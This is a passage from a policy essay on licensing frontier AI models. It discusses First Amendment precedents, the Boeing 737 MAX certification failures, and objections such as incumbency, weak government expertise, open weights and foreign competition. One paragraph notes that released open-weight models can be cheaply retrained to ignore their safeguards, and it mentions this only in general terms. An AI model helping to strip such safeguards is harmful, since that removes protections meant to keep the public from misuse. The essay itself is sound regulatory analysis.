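Developers might also argue that requiring a license violates their right to free speech. The closest precedents are from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a federal court accepted that source code, the text programmers write, could be protected speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only a machine reads. Mark and Scher think model weights are more like object code, because people don't use billions of numbers to communicate ideas. They do expect courts to protect the algorithms that researchers write and discuss. The law is unsettled,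 partly because *Bernstein* never reached the Supreme Court.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision from the censor, prompt review by a judge, and proof from the censor that the film was unprotected speech. A safety license normally puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If courts treated releasing a model like showing a film, the government might have to prove that the model was dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's provisional suspension orders, which most challengers could not take to court for up to 45 days, might also violate the requirement of prompt review.

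American courts have been more tolerant of permits that don't depend on the content of speech. A license that tested whether a model could hack into power stations would therefore be much easier to defend in court than one that tested the political content of its answers, as China's does.

Restricting AI research would be harder still. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow secrecy orders for research only if publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. It would probably be easier for the government to require a license to release a model than to stop someone from publishing a method that made such models ten times cheaper to train.

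### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Aircraft approval is a popular model for AI licensing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft's design before an airline can fly passengers in it. But the FAA authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this role, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them.

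In 2017, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made it much more powerful during development, but FAA staff did not fully understand the change. An international group of aviation regulators later found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots needed.

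Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that about 15 more crashes could happen over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the fleet three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

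In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that congressional investigators obtained, 39 percent of the authorized staff who responded reported undue pressure. Congress changed the system in 2020. The FAA now has to approve the employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with them can face fines.

An AI licensing office would be tempted to rely on developers in the same way, because they employ most of the experts and understand their own models best. The case suggests that the office should itself test any new ability that could cause a catastrophe, and should require developers to resubmit a safety feature or dangerous ability if they make it more powerful. The office must also be willing to suspend a popular product before the evidence is complete.

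Delegation can also work. US airlines had no crash that killed dozens of people between 2009 and 2025, a period when the FAA delegated a great deal of its work. The agency's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An AI authority could reasonably let a developer's staff check routine matters, such as whether the documentation is complete, and reserve its own experts for assessing dangerous abilities.

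### Objections to licensing

Critics fear that licenses would protect the largest companies from competition. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the Guha article, warns that licensing could burden organizations with less money and hinder useful safety research. Large AI companies have sometimes favoured licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that the company supported it.

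A high threshold would spare most small companies, but a complete exemption for universities would be risky. Mark and Scher argue that a license must cover powerful models from academia as well as industry, since the danger does not depend on who trained them. A cheap, fast license for researchers who keep a model on secure computers might reduce the burden on universities without exempting them. A start-up that wanted to sell a frontier model would still have to pay the full cost.

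The lack of expertise in government is a harder problem. Guha and colleagues note that the US already licenses some AI through the Food and Drug Administration, which had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024. The agency now also lets manufacturers include planned updates in their first application, so that they don't need a new approval for each one. But the maker of a tumour-detection device can say in advance what an update should do because the device has a single purpose, while the developer of a general model often can't. Stanford HAI expects setting up a dedicated agency and agreeing on criteria to take months, if not years.

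That is a reason to prepare early. A government could require developers to submit models for testing, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill proposes, and use the results to write standards before it starts refusing licenses. A dangerous model could arrive during this preparation, so from the beginning officials might need an emergency power to stop a release.

Guha and colleagues also ask whether licensing targets the right thing. They compare fears about AI and biological weapons with a 2010 panic over synthetic biology, when predictions of amateur bioterrorism did not come true. They found that Wikipedia gave pointers on creating a pandemic that were similar to those chatbots gave in a widely reported study. Models have become far more capable since 2024, so the Wikipedia comparison is now weak evidence that they add little. The broader point that licensing may have the wrong target still holds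 for biology, because a law requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders could block an attacker whichever model they used. Hacking has no equivalent supplier to control, because an attacker needs little more than a model and a computer.

Open weights limit what any license can achieve, because suspending the license would not remove the copies people already have. Anyone can cheaply retrain those copies to ignore the model's safeguards. A sensible application for an open release would therefore include tests of versions that experts had modified in this way. This standard might prevent the most capable open models from getting a license, which would protect the public from some misuse but also deprive outside researchers of models they can study freely.

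A license requirement would be hardest to enforce against foreign developers. The United States could require a Chinese company to get a license before selling an AI service to Americans, and could forbid American cloud companies from hosting an unlicensed model. But it could not easily stop someone from downloading the model from a server abroad. Strict licensing might also slow American developers while foreign ones continued. President Trump describes AI as a race with China, and some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

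This objection is stronger against a ban on training than against a license to release. Selling a model that helps people attack American hospitals is dangerous even if foreign competitors are making progress. But much of the benefit of pausing development would depend on other countries stopping too. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the government to seek agreements banning superintelligence worldwide, but its domestic pause would start immediately, whether or not any other country agreed.
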